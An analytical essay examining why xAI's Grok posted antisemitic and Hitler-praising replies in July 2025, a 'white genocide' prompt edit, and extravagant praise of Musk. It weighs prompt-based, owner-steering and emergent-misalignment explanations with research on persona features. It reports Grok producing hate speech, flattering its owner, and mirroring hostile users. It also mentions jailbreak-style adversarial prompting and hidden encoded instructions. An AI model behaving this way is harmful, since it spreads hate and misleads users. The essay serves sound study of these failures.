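The exchange under Andrew Torba's post shows how the three might work together. Torba had posted a screenshot of one of Grok's antisemitic answers, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes*. In the reply that named Hitler, Grok accepted the question's premise, matched the mood and gave the name the audience was hoping for. The reply ended with "every damn time", a phrase Grok had been using in other threads that day. If Grok could read the screenshot, its earlier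 answer was part of the context for this reply, which would help explain why its replies got worse as the day went on.

xAI described the effects in much the same way. It wrote that the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances for the sake of an engaging reply, to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread, and to put earlier posts ahead of "responding responsibly" or refusing.

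### The case for the account

This explanation is much better than the one xAI gave for May. xAI provided the text of the instructions and a start time, and someone with the right model could test the cause it named by running the same threads with and without the three lines. The explanation is also somewhat embarrassing for xAI, since the offending instructions were its own.

xAI's account fits much of what people saw. xAI wrote that no other service using a Grok model was affected, which agrees with reports that the private app behaved normally. A fault in software that only the reply bot used would have this result. Grok's opinions on 8 July also varied with the person asking, and thezvi notes that it opposed genocidal "solutions" when a Jewish user asked. Even a small change in instructions could be enough. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek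 that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

The style of the replies also changed. Over the weekend, Grok had written about Jews and Hollywood in a padded, essay-like style, with phrases such as "Critics substantiate" and "Theories suggest" and a reference to UCLA reports. CNN reported that by Tuesday, when a user asked who controls the government, Grok began "Ah, the million-dollar question", then remarked on one group's share of top jobs and added "Stats don't lie, but is it control or just smarts?" It told its critics that "truth ain't always comfy". The old instructions to sound human, be engaging and leave out citations could well have produced this difference. The sample is small, and people picked these replies because they were shocking. Still, the change in style is probably the best evidence in the replies themselves that something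 new reached the bot between Sunday and Tuesday.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) also provides independent evidence that Grok copies its users. The study collected more than a million posts from conversations with the reply bot between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, about 0.09%, as toxic, and three annotators then looked at what had led up to each one. Toxic replies rarely came unprompted. They were concentrated in conversations where users had asked Grok to play a character or had been aggressive or profane themselves. For example, one user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which gave a correct explanation of muscle proteins and swore repeatedly as well.

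The study supports the mechanism better than it supports xAI's date for it. One of the flagged replies, which begins by calling the user a "dipshit", gives its own date as 17 March, almost four months before the update. Either Grok copied hostile users without the old instructions, or xAI had similar ones in force at other times. Evidence that Grok copied profanity is also weak evidence that it copied antisemitism. The classifier found no threats or identity attacks, although the collection period includes 8 July. The most likely reason is that X had already deleted the worst posts, a gap that Migliarini and colleagues warn about.

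### What is missing from the ablation report

xAI published the conclusion of its ablations and almost nothing else.

Grok's replies to the same prompt can vary by chance, so one test means little. The effect of a single line, with the other instructions in place, is the difference between the share of antisemitic replies to a given thread when the line is included and the share when it is removed. xAI gave neither figure for any line and did not say how many trials it had run. The number of trials matters most when failures are rare. Suppose Grok gave an antisemitic reply once in every 200 attempts with a certain line in its prompt. Twenty clean replies after staff removed that line would prove very little, because twenty attempts with the line still in place would all be clean about 90% of the time.

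xAI did not identify its test threads either. It wrote that after the repair it simulated the posts and threads that had "triggered the undesired responses", but not which ones these were or whether it had used the same set for the ablations. If staff tested only threads that were already full of hate, they would have found the lines that make Grok copy hateful threads, and they would have missed anything that made it antisemitic elsewhere.

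It is also unclear whether the three lines caused harm individually or only in combination, and whether the test prompt also contained the lines xAI had published that weekend. If every test included those newer lines, the results cannot show that the old ones would have had any effect without them. xAI was testing the effect of the instructions' wording, but its account leaves that wording slightly uncertain. Its list of added instructions has "You tell like it is", while its list of the instructions it blamed has "You tell it like it is". xAI also quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that does not appear in the list of added instructions in those words.

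xAI's omission of the model version is more serious. CBS News and Czopek both attribute the posts to Grok 3. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought the update was likely a "soft launch" of Grok 4 and that a real fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI could have settled the question by naming the model connected to the bot on 8 July, but it instead described how it evaluates new models in general.

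By the time xAI published its full statement, it had deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system, added a filter and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Any of these changes could have stopped the posts, so the fact that they stopped doesn't show that the old instructions caused them.

xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is true in the sense that the update did not change the model's weights, but the weights may still have contributed to the posts. Removing lines from the prompt and testing the same model each time can show that a line affected that model's output, but not that it would have affected another model's.

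### Replies from before the update

xAI's start time is easy to check against the press, at least for the replies about Hollywood. TechCrunch published an article by Ha (2025), in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*, on 6 July. An Indian outlet, NewsX, followed with a report by Amin (2025), in *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?*, whose headline also mentions "Jewish Execs". Its time stamp is 8:26 AM on 7 July in India, which was 7:56 PM on 6 July in California. The update came 27 hours later.

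The posts are also dated. MobileSyrup (2025) embedded two of Grok's replies from 6 July, one about "subversive tropes" in Hollywood and one about the motives of "Jewish Hollywood leaders", and a reply from 7 July in which Grok was already defending itself against the controversy. CNN quotes another 6 July reply, about "historical Jewish overrepresentation in studios". Axios dates the reply about Jewish executives to 5 July, and the Daily Dot found that users had dug up strange replies from as early as that day. Time zones may explain some of the difference between 5 and 6 July. Either way, the "Jewish executives" replies came at least 27 hours before the update, and probably about two days before.

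xAI's account may still be right about 8 July. The company was explaining "what happened on July 8th", and none of the weekend replies about Hollywood is as extreme as the praise of Hitler. The old instructions may have made an already faulty bot much worse. But they cannot be the "root cause" of antisemitic replies that Grok posted before they were switched on. In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, so something changed between that answer and 5 July that xAI's statement does not cover.

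The published prompt does not obviously explain the first partisan answers. NPR reports that xAI added to it on Sunday 6 July, and thezvi quotes an X user who noticed, when those answers appeared, that the public prompts "haven't changed". But the public copy could lag behind the live one, so xAI may have changed the live instructions earlier, perhaps by 4 July, when Musk announced the improvement.

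xAI's defenders could answer that the Hollywood replies were a separate and milder failure, because users had led Grok there step by step. That is a fair description of the thread, but it does not help xAI much. Following users step by step into antisemitism is what the company says the old instructions caused, and here Grok was doing it without them.

### Threads with nothing antisemitic to copy

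The historian Angus Johnston also disputed the account, calling the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified" on Bluesky, Ha reports. He objected that some of Grok's antisemitic replies came in threads with no earlier antisemitic posts. If so, Grok could not have copied the antisemitism from those threads.

Several reports support his account. According to CNN, the reply that made "every damn time" notorious was to a user who had asked Grok to identify a woman in an image. The question about who controls the government may have been meant to elicit a conspiracy theory, but it did not mention Jews. *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed* (Zahn, 2025) quotes Grok's answer, in which Grok itself brought up the overrepresented "group". Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* mentions posts in which Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi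 code for "Heil Hitler", without context or prompting, and others in which it raised "Cindy Steinberg" unprompted.

The Steinberg replies also fit xAI's account poorly in another way. The post that started them was vicious, but its targets were the dead children. A bot that reflected its tone might have been angry or cruel, but the theory about Jewish surnames had to come from somewhere else. Users also objected to the replies. CBS News reports that Grok admitted several times that it had identified the wrong person, then went on making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. A bot that was merely too eager to please should have dropped the subject.

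One possible reply is that a thread that looks clean may have contained hidden instructions or posts that were later deleted. Material planted in one place can also turn up in another. thezvi relays a case from that week in which Grok tagged a user known as Pliny the Liberator in a stranger's thread and referred to a trick he had played on it earlier that day. The thread included an image with an encoded message. Hidden text may therefore explain a few of the exchanges, but it is a poor explanation for a trope that, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, Grok repeated more than 100 times within an hour.

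A better reply is that Grok could search X and bring posts from anywhere on it into its context, whatever the thread was about. CBS News reports that it appeared to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. When users asked about the phrase, Grok cited the message board 4chan and X threads where people "notice" Jewish surnames, though its answers about such things are weak evidence. A user could ask an innocent question in a clean thread, and Grok could still answer after reading neo-Nazi jokes about the name Steinberg. If so, Johnston is right about the threads but has not shown that Grok had nothing to copy.

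That supports xAI's general claim that Grok had become "susceptible to existing X user posts". It gives much less support to Musk's remark about user prompts, or to the ablations, because the effects xAI reported concern the user and the thread. If the antisemitism came in through search, a more likely cause is the instruction to bring up any related news or backstory, which xAI listed but did not blame. The other possibility is that a change in the search system affected which posts Grok found and how much weight it gave them.

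## The case that Grok's owner steered it

xAI's explanations describe how bad instructions reached the reply bot. They don't explain why the instructions that caused trouble in February, May and July 2025 all pushed Grok towards things that Musk was saying himself. Many critics thought the answer was Musk.

### An order or a known wish

Some of these critics hold that Musk ordered the specific change behind an outburst. That claim requires evidence that he told someone to make the change. Others make the weaker claim that his staff knew what he wanted from Grok and acted on it, with or without an order, which requires only evidence that his wishes were plain and that the company's changes matched them.

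Few people have said outright that Grok was following Musk's instructions. Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025) quotes the social commentator Mukhethwa Dzhugudzha, who said of the May replies that Grok was "doing exactly what Elon Musk told it to do". Dzhugudzha relied on Grok's statement that its creators had instructed it. That statement is poor evidence about the instructions and does not mention Musk.

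Mark Riedl came close to claiming that Grok's owner steered it in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* He thought xAI might have amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. He said nobody does that by accident, and that he "wouldn't put it past certain individuals" to demand it. But he also suggested botched fine-tuning or a poorly tested system prompt as possible causes, and xAI confirmed a prompt edit a day later.

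In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman blamed Musk's "recent modifications to Grok" for the antisemitic posts in July, though he disclaimed any expertise in the technology. He also thought Musk was having a hard time fixing the result, which suggests that Krugman did not think Musk had intended it. Jezebel's *Grok's Nazi Turn Was a Feature, Not a Bug* makes a weaker claim than its title implies. It treats the posts as symptoms of Musk's ideology, and an ideology can shape a product without any order about particular posts.

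DiResta accused xAI of "imposing a clear political bias and editorial stance" in May, but wrote that it was unclear who had made the edit. Platformer called the episode a political project and concluded that chatbots "ultimately" express "what their creators tell them to", but noted that the company had named nobody. It also quoted the writer Max Read, who thought Musk's attempts to manipulate Grok might backfire, because people who can see an owner's influence on a chatbot will distrust it as they would a newspaper. In July, Read discussed Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's views in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* He wrote that nobody would be shocked to learn of an instruction behind it, either from Musk or from engineers "eager to curry his favor or avoid his wrath".

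DiResta compared the May episode with one at Google. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers, apparently because the company had tried to stop it from returning only men for requests such as "images of lawyers". Musk said this exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". DiResta enjoyed the irony, but the comparison also shows that a failure can reveal which way a company has been pushing its product without revealing a request for the specific output. Nobody supposes that Google wanted Asian Nazis when it tried to make the pictures more varied.

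### South Africa in the week of 14 May

Musk, who is from South Africa, had long been interested in the subject, and Grok had already contradicted him on it. On 24 March he wrote that the "legacy media" never mentioned white genocide in South Africa because it did not fit their narrative. Gizmodo reports that when a user asked Grok to check the claim, it replied that no trustworthy sources supported it.

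The first white South Africans granted refugee status by the Trump administration landed near Washington on Monday 12 May. The Independent puts their number at 59. Euronews (2025) observed that Musk's and Grok's commentary on the subject both escalated that week. On Tuesday, according to Straight Arrow News, Musk shared a post about a South African road lined with white crosses, each supposedly representing a murdered white person. The post had 43 million views by the time Gizmodo wrote about it. In the top question under the post, a user asked Grok for a fact check, and Grok answered that the crosses honoured farm attack victims of all races.

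xAI dates the unauthorized edit to the early hours of Wednesday. So within about two days the refugees landed, Musk promoted a false claim about murdered white farmers to an enormous audience, and someone changed Grok's instructions on that very subject. Underneath Musk's post, his own chatbot was correcting him. It is easy to see why people suspected him.

The sequence is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Gizmodo gives no time for the correction under the crosses post, so it may have come after the edit. The refugees were also widely covered in the news, so an employee who shared Musk's opinions, or who had seen his posts and hoped to please him, would have had the same reason to act that week. The timing makes it unlikely that the subject was a coincidence, but it doesn't show whether Musk was behind the edit or a sympathetic employee made it on their own.

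The crudeness of the edit also doesn't show whether Grok's owner or an employee was behind it. Matthew Guzdial told 404 Media that it isn't easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, and that whoever changed Grok had done it "quickly and haphazardly". An impatient owner could have been responsible for such an edit, and so could an employee working at night without a reviewer.

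Grok's answers that day are evidence against the idea that it was successfully ordered to endorse Musk's view. The user who had questioned Musk's March post asked on Wednesday whether anything had changed, and Grok contradicted Musk again, answering that no credible evidence supported the claim. Gizmodo also got normal replies to two tests, one about a famous joke post on the cost of candles and one about an article in *Time*. Perhaps the edit was not in force when Grok wrote these replies, or it didn't affect every reply.

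Musk's conduct afterwards is weak evidence either way. According to Platformer, he posted several more claims about violence and discrimination against white South Africans, and Vice mentions that he was promoting a "documentary" which it calls white nationalist. DiResta noted that Musk had not acknowledged Grok's replies, though he had posted about his new character in the video game Diablo. He might have kept quiet because he had ordered the edit, or because his chatbot had embarrassed him on a subject he cared about.

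### From "parroting legacy media" to the July prompt

In June and July, by contrast, Musk complained about Grok in public and promised to change it. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk continues to rage at his chatbot for citing facts* describes earlier friction in May, when Grok found "no evidence" for a claim about George Soros and Bill Gates. Musk's more important complaint came on 17 June, after a user asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly, citing the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and mass shootings, including one in El Paso. It added that left-wing violence was rising but was less lethal and often aimed at property, and it warned that biased reporting might distort the picture.

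Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false". He wrote that "Grok is parroting legacy media" and that he was working on it, a remark Gizmodo put in its headline. Gold pointed out in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security. Within three days, Musk promised a major update that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge".

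On 21 June, Musk asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, which he defined as things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found replies claiming that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions. Nobody outside xAI knows whether any of this was used to train a model. But the request is unusually direct evidence of steering, because Musk was choosing the kind of material he wanted Grok to learn from.

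Then, on Friday 4 July, Musk announced: "We have improved @Grok significantly". Users, he wrote, should "notice a difference" when they asked it questions. Over the weekend xAI added two lines to the bot's published system prompt. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The other told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, provided that they were well substantiated. (Michigan Public dates the change to Sunday. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, speaking to Quiroz-Gutierrez, put it on Monday.)

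These lines closely match Musk's posts. He had complained about the legacy media, and Grok was now instructed to presume the media biased. He had asked for claims that were politically incorrect but true, and the new instruction set the same two conditions in the same order. Someone at xAI either took the wording from Musk or knew it well enough to reproduce it. For the published July prompt, the weaker claim hardly needs more evidence, although Quiroz-Gutierrez rightly wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes himself.

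Whatever deliberate change to Grok Musk was announcing on 4 July may also have caused the replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood. The timing fits, and the replies began before the update that xAI blamed. This explanation fits the praise of Hitler on 8 July less well, because xAI blamed that on older lines in Grok's instructions, and neither those lines nor the ones added that weekend mention Jews.

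### The New York Times tests

The most systematic evidence of steering comes from a New York Times analysis published at the start of September 2025, *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the interface programmers use to access a model directly. Each time, they placed one of xAI's past system prompts before the questions to recreate an older version of the public bot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes this procedure, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that the reporters asked the questions repeatedly. They collected thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political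 Answers* (2025).

The questions came from a survey that measures ideology, so the reporters could assess whether each answer had moved left or right between versions. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, mainly those about government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). With 41 questions, at least 21 answers moved right, about 14 moved left and no more than six stayed where they were. The leftward shift is the more surprising result, because it took Grok further from Musk's views while the company was trying to bring it closer to them. The Decoder writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics and doesn't mention the shift. heise online also reports that the gap between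 subjects widened.

These figures show the direction of the changes but not their size. An answer that became slightly less hedged counts as much as one that reversed completely. Placing free-text answers on a political scale also takes judgement, especially when they are evasive.

The Times' examples, which The Decoder and heise online summarise, follow the published prompts through the summer:

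| Date in 2025 | State of the instructions | Grok's answers in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The first prompts published after the South Africa episode | Declined to name the more violent side "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers | Associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016 |
| Just after the outburst of 8 July | xAI had withdrawn that instruction | A sharp move to the left |
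| 11 July | xAI had told Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly | More than half the answers to the right of where they had been |

On 15 July, xAI went back to an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

Grok's change of answer about the number of genders is weaker evidence of steering than it seems. On 8 July it said the number was "potentially infinite", and by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. The first answer probably dates from the brief period after xAI had withdrawn the "politically incorrect" line, when Grok's answers moved to the left. If so, much of the change over those three days was a return from an unusual position.

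The answer about political violence is a better example. Musk complained about it on 17 June, and 19 days later new instructions reversed it, although neither of the two new lines mentioned violence. On 10 July, a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named polarisation fuelled by misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised to users for the "idiotic response" and promised to "fix in the morning", The Daily Beast reported. The next day xAI changed the instructions, and Grok's answer became low fertility rates, a frequent worry of Musk's. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), a radio interview with Kate Conger of the Times, uses this as its main example.

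In this case the strong claim is close to proved, because Musk promised to change one particular answer and it changed overnight. But The Daily Beast noted that it wasn't clear which answer he would have preferred. Staff may have asked him or guessed. Or they may have written a general instruction, and Grok chose fertility as its answer by itself. This is plausible because Grok 4, which had replaced Grok 3 the day before, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering.

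The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses as "Unprompted Grok", which runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, though they may still lean left, since studies that eWeek mentions found that most major chatbots do. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because if Grok's slant came only from its training data, it should have appeared with or without the instructions.

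The study measures the effect of instructions that xAI published. xAI never published the May edit, so nobody could replay it, and survey questions do not recreate a thread full of neo-Nazis goading a bot. The tests show that the company repeatedly moved Grok's politics, often soon after its owner had complained, but they do not show who wrote or approved each line. eWeek's summary of the study wrongly reports that a rogue employee was blamed for the July incident, when that was the explanation for May.

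### The greatest person in modern history

In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It wrote that he was fitter than LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and able to beat Mike Tyson in a fight. It also wrote that it would have picked him over the star quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft "without hesitation", and that he would make "a better communist than Joseph Stalin". Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* collects these examples and others. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* reports that Grok rated him a better role model than Jesus and better than Hitler at conquering Europe.

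Grok's answers to moral dilemmas were nastier. In one, it said it would vaporise Slovakia to save Musk's brain. Landymore's *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet* describes another, in which it chose Musk's brain over the lives of the world's Jews.

Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting", which means wording questions to get a model past its limits, had manipulated Grok into "absurdly positive" statements about him. He had given a similar explanation on 9 July, when he called Grok too compliant to users. The explanation is plausible for the sillier comparisons, because once people saw that Grok would rank Musk above anyone, they competed to find the most ridiculous contest. But it doesn't explain why Grok behaved like that in the first place. When one user asked who the single greatest person in modern history was, Grok named Musk. The Daily Beast found that many of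 the questions were open-ended. Engadget pointed out that the praise had started around the time of the Grok 4.1 update a few days before. When Engadget asked why the posts were disappearing, the company replied with "Legacy Media Lies".

404 Media concluded that somebody had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok to exalt its owner. But the result made Musk a laughing stock, and he joined in by posting an insult about his own weight and intelligence. It therefore seems more likely that a change meant only to make Grok kinder to Musk, or less ready to repeat criticism of him, went too far, as Google's change to Gemini had. This is a guess, and xAI has published nothing that could test it.

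Grok's praise of Musk in November is modest evidence that he steered it in the earlier episodes. It adds another case in which Grok's errors favoured him, after the February instruction to ignore sources critical of him. But in February Grok also answered that Musk deserved the death penalty, and nobody takes that as evidence of what he wanted. Critics who count the errors that flattered Musk should also count the hostile ones.

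### The answers Musk did not want

Grok's answers have also continued to contradict Musk in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that an answer in January 2025 described him as not a good person. An answer in November 2024 had listed him among the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X. Platformer noted in May that Grok's answers often contradicted his views on immigration and transgender people. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times, as quoted by eWeek, "It's not that easy to control." He said that answers critical of Musk and his positions appeared every day.

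That was still happening more than a year later. On the night of 8 November 2026, Musk replied to a meme about "white guilt" that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and he asked Grok whether its claims were true. Grok rated them "mostly accurate". When another user asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, Grok answered "Yes" and quoted posts in which the account's owner took being called a Nazi as a compliment. It added in a follow-up that Musk had replied to and reposted the account several times before. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) presents this as a chatbot turning on its creator. Grok's first answer deserves as much notice, because it endorsed a racist meme when Musk asked about it.

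Answers in which Grok contradicts Musk probably look more common than they are, because people enjoy sharing screenshots of them. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok simply gives the answers Musk wants, but they fit the Times' results, in which xAI moved Grok's answers to the right on some subjects while its answers on others moved left. A line in a system prompt can change how a model treats the media in general without stopping it from finding an account's old posts and reporting what they contain.

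If xAI could not reliably get the answers Musk asked for in public, an outburst that happens to suit his politics is weak evidence that he requested it. The case for steering is strong without that evidence, because Musk said openly that he was changing Grok's politics and his company's instructions followed his complaints. The case that he ordered either outburst is much weaker. No message from Musk about the May edit has come out, and no witness has described one. Press coverage from that week quotes no complaint by him about Grok's answers on South Africa, of the kind he made freely in June. His public demands match the instructions xAI added on the weekend of 4–6 July, but they do not show that he asked for the older lines to be restored, or for anything like what Grok posted the following Tuesday.

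## The case that the model went beyond what anyone asked

According to the emergent drift explanation, Grok's praise of Hitler came from the model, without anyone at xAI asking for it. thezvi quotes two reactions from that week. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about losing control of AI since the early 2000s, was amazed that a company could "accidentally" make its AI proclaim itself MechaHitler. James Medlock, another X user, thought the result looked more like a success, given Musk's own posts.

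Most accounts of drift start from the fact that a language model learns from text by every kind of writer. It can therefore continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a troll or a film villain, and its training and its context determine which voice comes out. As a rough formula,

P(reply | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(reply | character, context)

where the sum runs over all the characters that the model can imitate. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, describe a recent theory of this kind, in which a model constantly selects the character that best suits the text. Nobody has found a tidy list of characters inside a model, so the formula is only a picture. But it helps to explain how a small request could have a large effect. Anything that makes one character more likely also brings along that character's other habits, including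 ones that nobody wanted.

Further training can make a character more likely in every conversation, and hostile text in the context can make it more likely within a single thread. What a model has learned about Grok and its owner may also affect which character appears, particularly when a user asks for Grok's own opinion.

### Bad behaviour that spreads from training

thezvi raised the possibility of emergent misalignment on 9 July, the day after the worst posts. The term comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

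That June, OpenAI researchers repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave every copy 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

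Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a copy of the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong ones. Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health data was wrong, though with code it took three quarters.

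To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They found the features that became more active after the bad training and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in an unmodified GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment.

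Their explanation fits the formula above. Fine-tuning favours any internal change that makes the training answers more likely. GPT-4o had already learned what villains sound like, and a villain would give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that persona makes thousands of bad answers more likely at once. It also changes what the model says about money, power and other people, because villains have views on those too. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for wrong answers wrote about adopting a "bad boy" or an "edgy persona" before replying.

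Anthropic's work on persona vectors, from August 2025, treats a character trait as a direction in the model's internal activity. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers take the average activity when the model shows a trait, such as malice, and subtract the average when it does not:

v = mean(activity with the trait) − mean(activity without it)

Adding a multiple of v while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting one suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector for monitoring, since fine-tuning can unintentionally shift a model's character.

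In later work, Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and it adopted his persona. None of the facts had to be hateful, because together they fit Hitler better than anyone else. This is probably the most useful experiment for thinking about Grok's posts in July. If xAI had trained Grok on many "politically incorrect" claims, each of which someone at the company could defend, the claims together might still have fit one unpleasant kind of speaker best.

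Studies from 2026 confirm the effect but suggest it is less uniform. Sturgeon and colleagues tested three openly available models that had undergone training of this kind. None had given misaligned answers before the training, but afterwards they did so at rates of 12.6%, 10% and 6%, with the lowest rate in the largest model. Rates depend a good deal on the model and the grading. Wang and colleagues mention another team that got 40% from a model the same size as the one that scored 12.6%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up all carried those traits over to new subjects, though the evil character carried over more weakly than the others.

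Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether such a model is only playing a role. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Telling a model to be Charles Darwin changed what it wrote but hardly changed how it represented the truth. Emergent misalignment changed both, and the false statements that moved furthest towards "true" were ones that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. When the researchers challenged the largest misaligned model on false claims, it defended them 56% of the time, while a version fine-tuned to play historical figures defended their outdated beliefs only 14% of the time.

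None of these experiments tested the Grok of July 2025. Their findings apply to that model only if xAI had fine-tuned it towards such content, which xAI has not confirmed.

There are some hints that Grok went beyond what anyone asked. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and posts the results on X, took Musk's posts as a sign that fine-tuning was under way. Musk asked for "divisive facts" 13 days before he announced an improved Grok, enough time for a modest round of fine-tuning, and the false health claims that some users sent him look rather like the wrong health advice in OpenAI's experiment. Another X user, Arthur B, joked that xAI must have trained Grok on insecure code, then suggested that the company had more likely tried to extract a political ideology from clusters of accounts that Musk follows. thezvi did not know how much emergent misalignment had contributed, but guessed that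 it was more than zero and possibly a lot.

roon, the AI researcher, gave a reason why a push to the right might overshoot. The helpful assistant that companies train their models to play is most at home among encyclopedias and news articles, which roon calls left-liberal. A developer who pushes it hard instead of carefully may not get the same assistant with more conservative opinions. In the terms of the formula, the push may simply make a different character more likely.

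One difficulty is that xAI would presumably have used posts written by people. Wang and colleagues tried several sets of human-written data, including naturally wrong answers to maths questions and real code with security flaws. In the safety-trained GPT-4o, misalignment appeared only when the model also became incoherent, and it was below 1% once they excluded incoherent versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the kind of text behind the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features directly produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. A model can evidently learn villainous behaviour from ordinary text, but that does not mean a batch of opinionated posts would trigger it.

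The private Grok app is a bigger problem for this explanation, because a change to the weights affects every product that uses them, and by all accounts the app behaved normally. So training alone could explain the July posts only if the reply bot was running a different model. Emergent misalignment should also have sometimes shown up in answers about everyday subjects such as money and medicine. The answers people shared that week were mostly about politics, Jews and named individuals, although those were also the subjects on which people were trying to elicit bad answers from Grok.

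The posts soon stopped, but that is not evidence that training didn't cause them. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment to 0.1%. If Grok had the same problem, xAI could have fixed it within days.

### Hostile text in the context

A model can start writing like a neo-Nazi without any change to its weights. In thezvi's account of how this might happen, the model first produces a hostile sentence, perhaps because a user led it there or because its sources were full of such sentences. That sentence becomes part of the text the model has to continue, and the most likely continuation is whatever a person who wrote it would write next.

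This can also happen across replies on X. It may have happened under Andrew Torba's post, where Grok could have read a screenshot of one of its earlier answers. thezvi also points out that many people on X hint at things they know better than to write outright. If a model treats those hints as true and its operator has told it not to hold back, it will state them openly.

If this explanation is right, Grok's replies should be worst among hostile users and get worse as the hostile material accumulates, while private conversations stay normal. This pattern fits what happened on 8 July well.

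Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what makes harmful text spread in this way. They gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by unrelated questions. They presented the same advice either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as earlier answers. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

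When the researchers then added an instruction to continue in the same style, the rate for the documents rose from 0% to 68% in the test with financial advice. The same instruction did no harm when the documents contained safe advice, so the increase depended on both the bad advice and the instruction.

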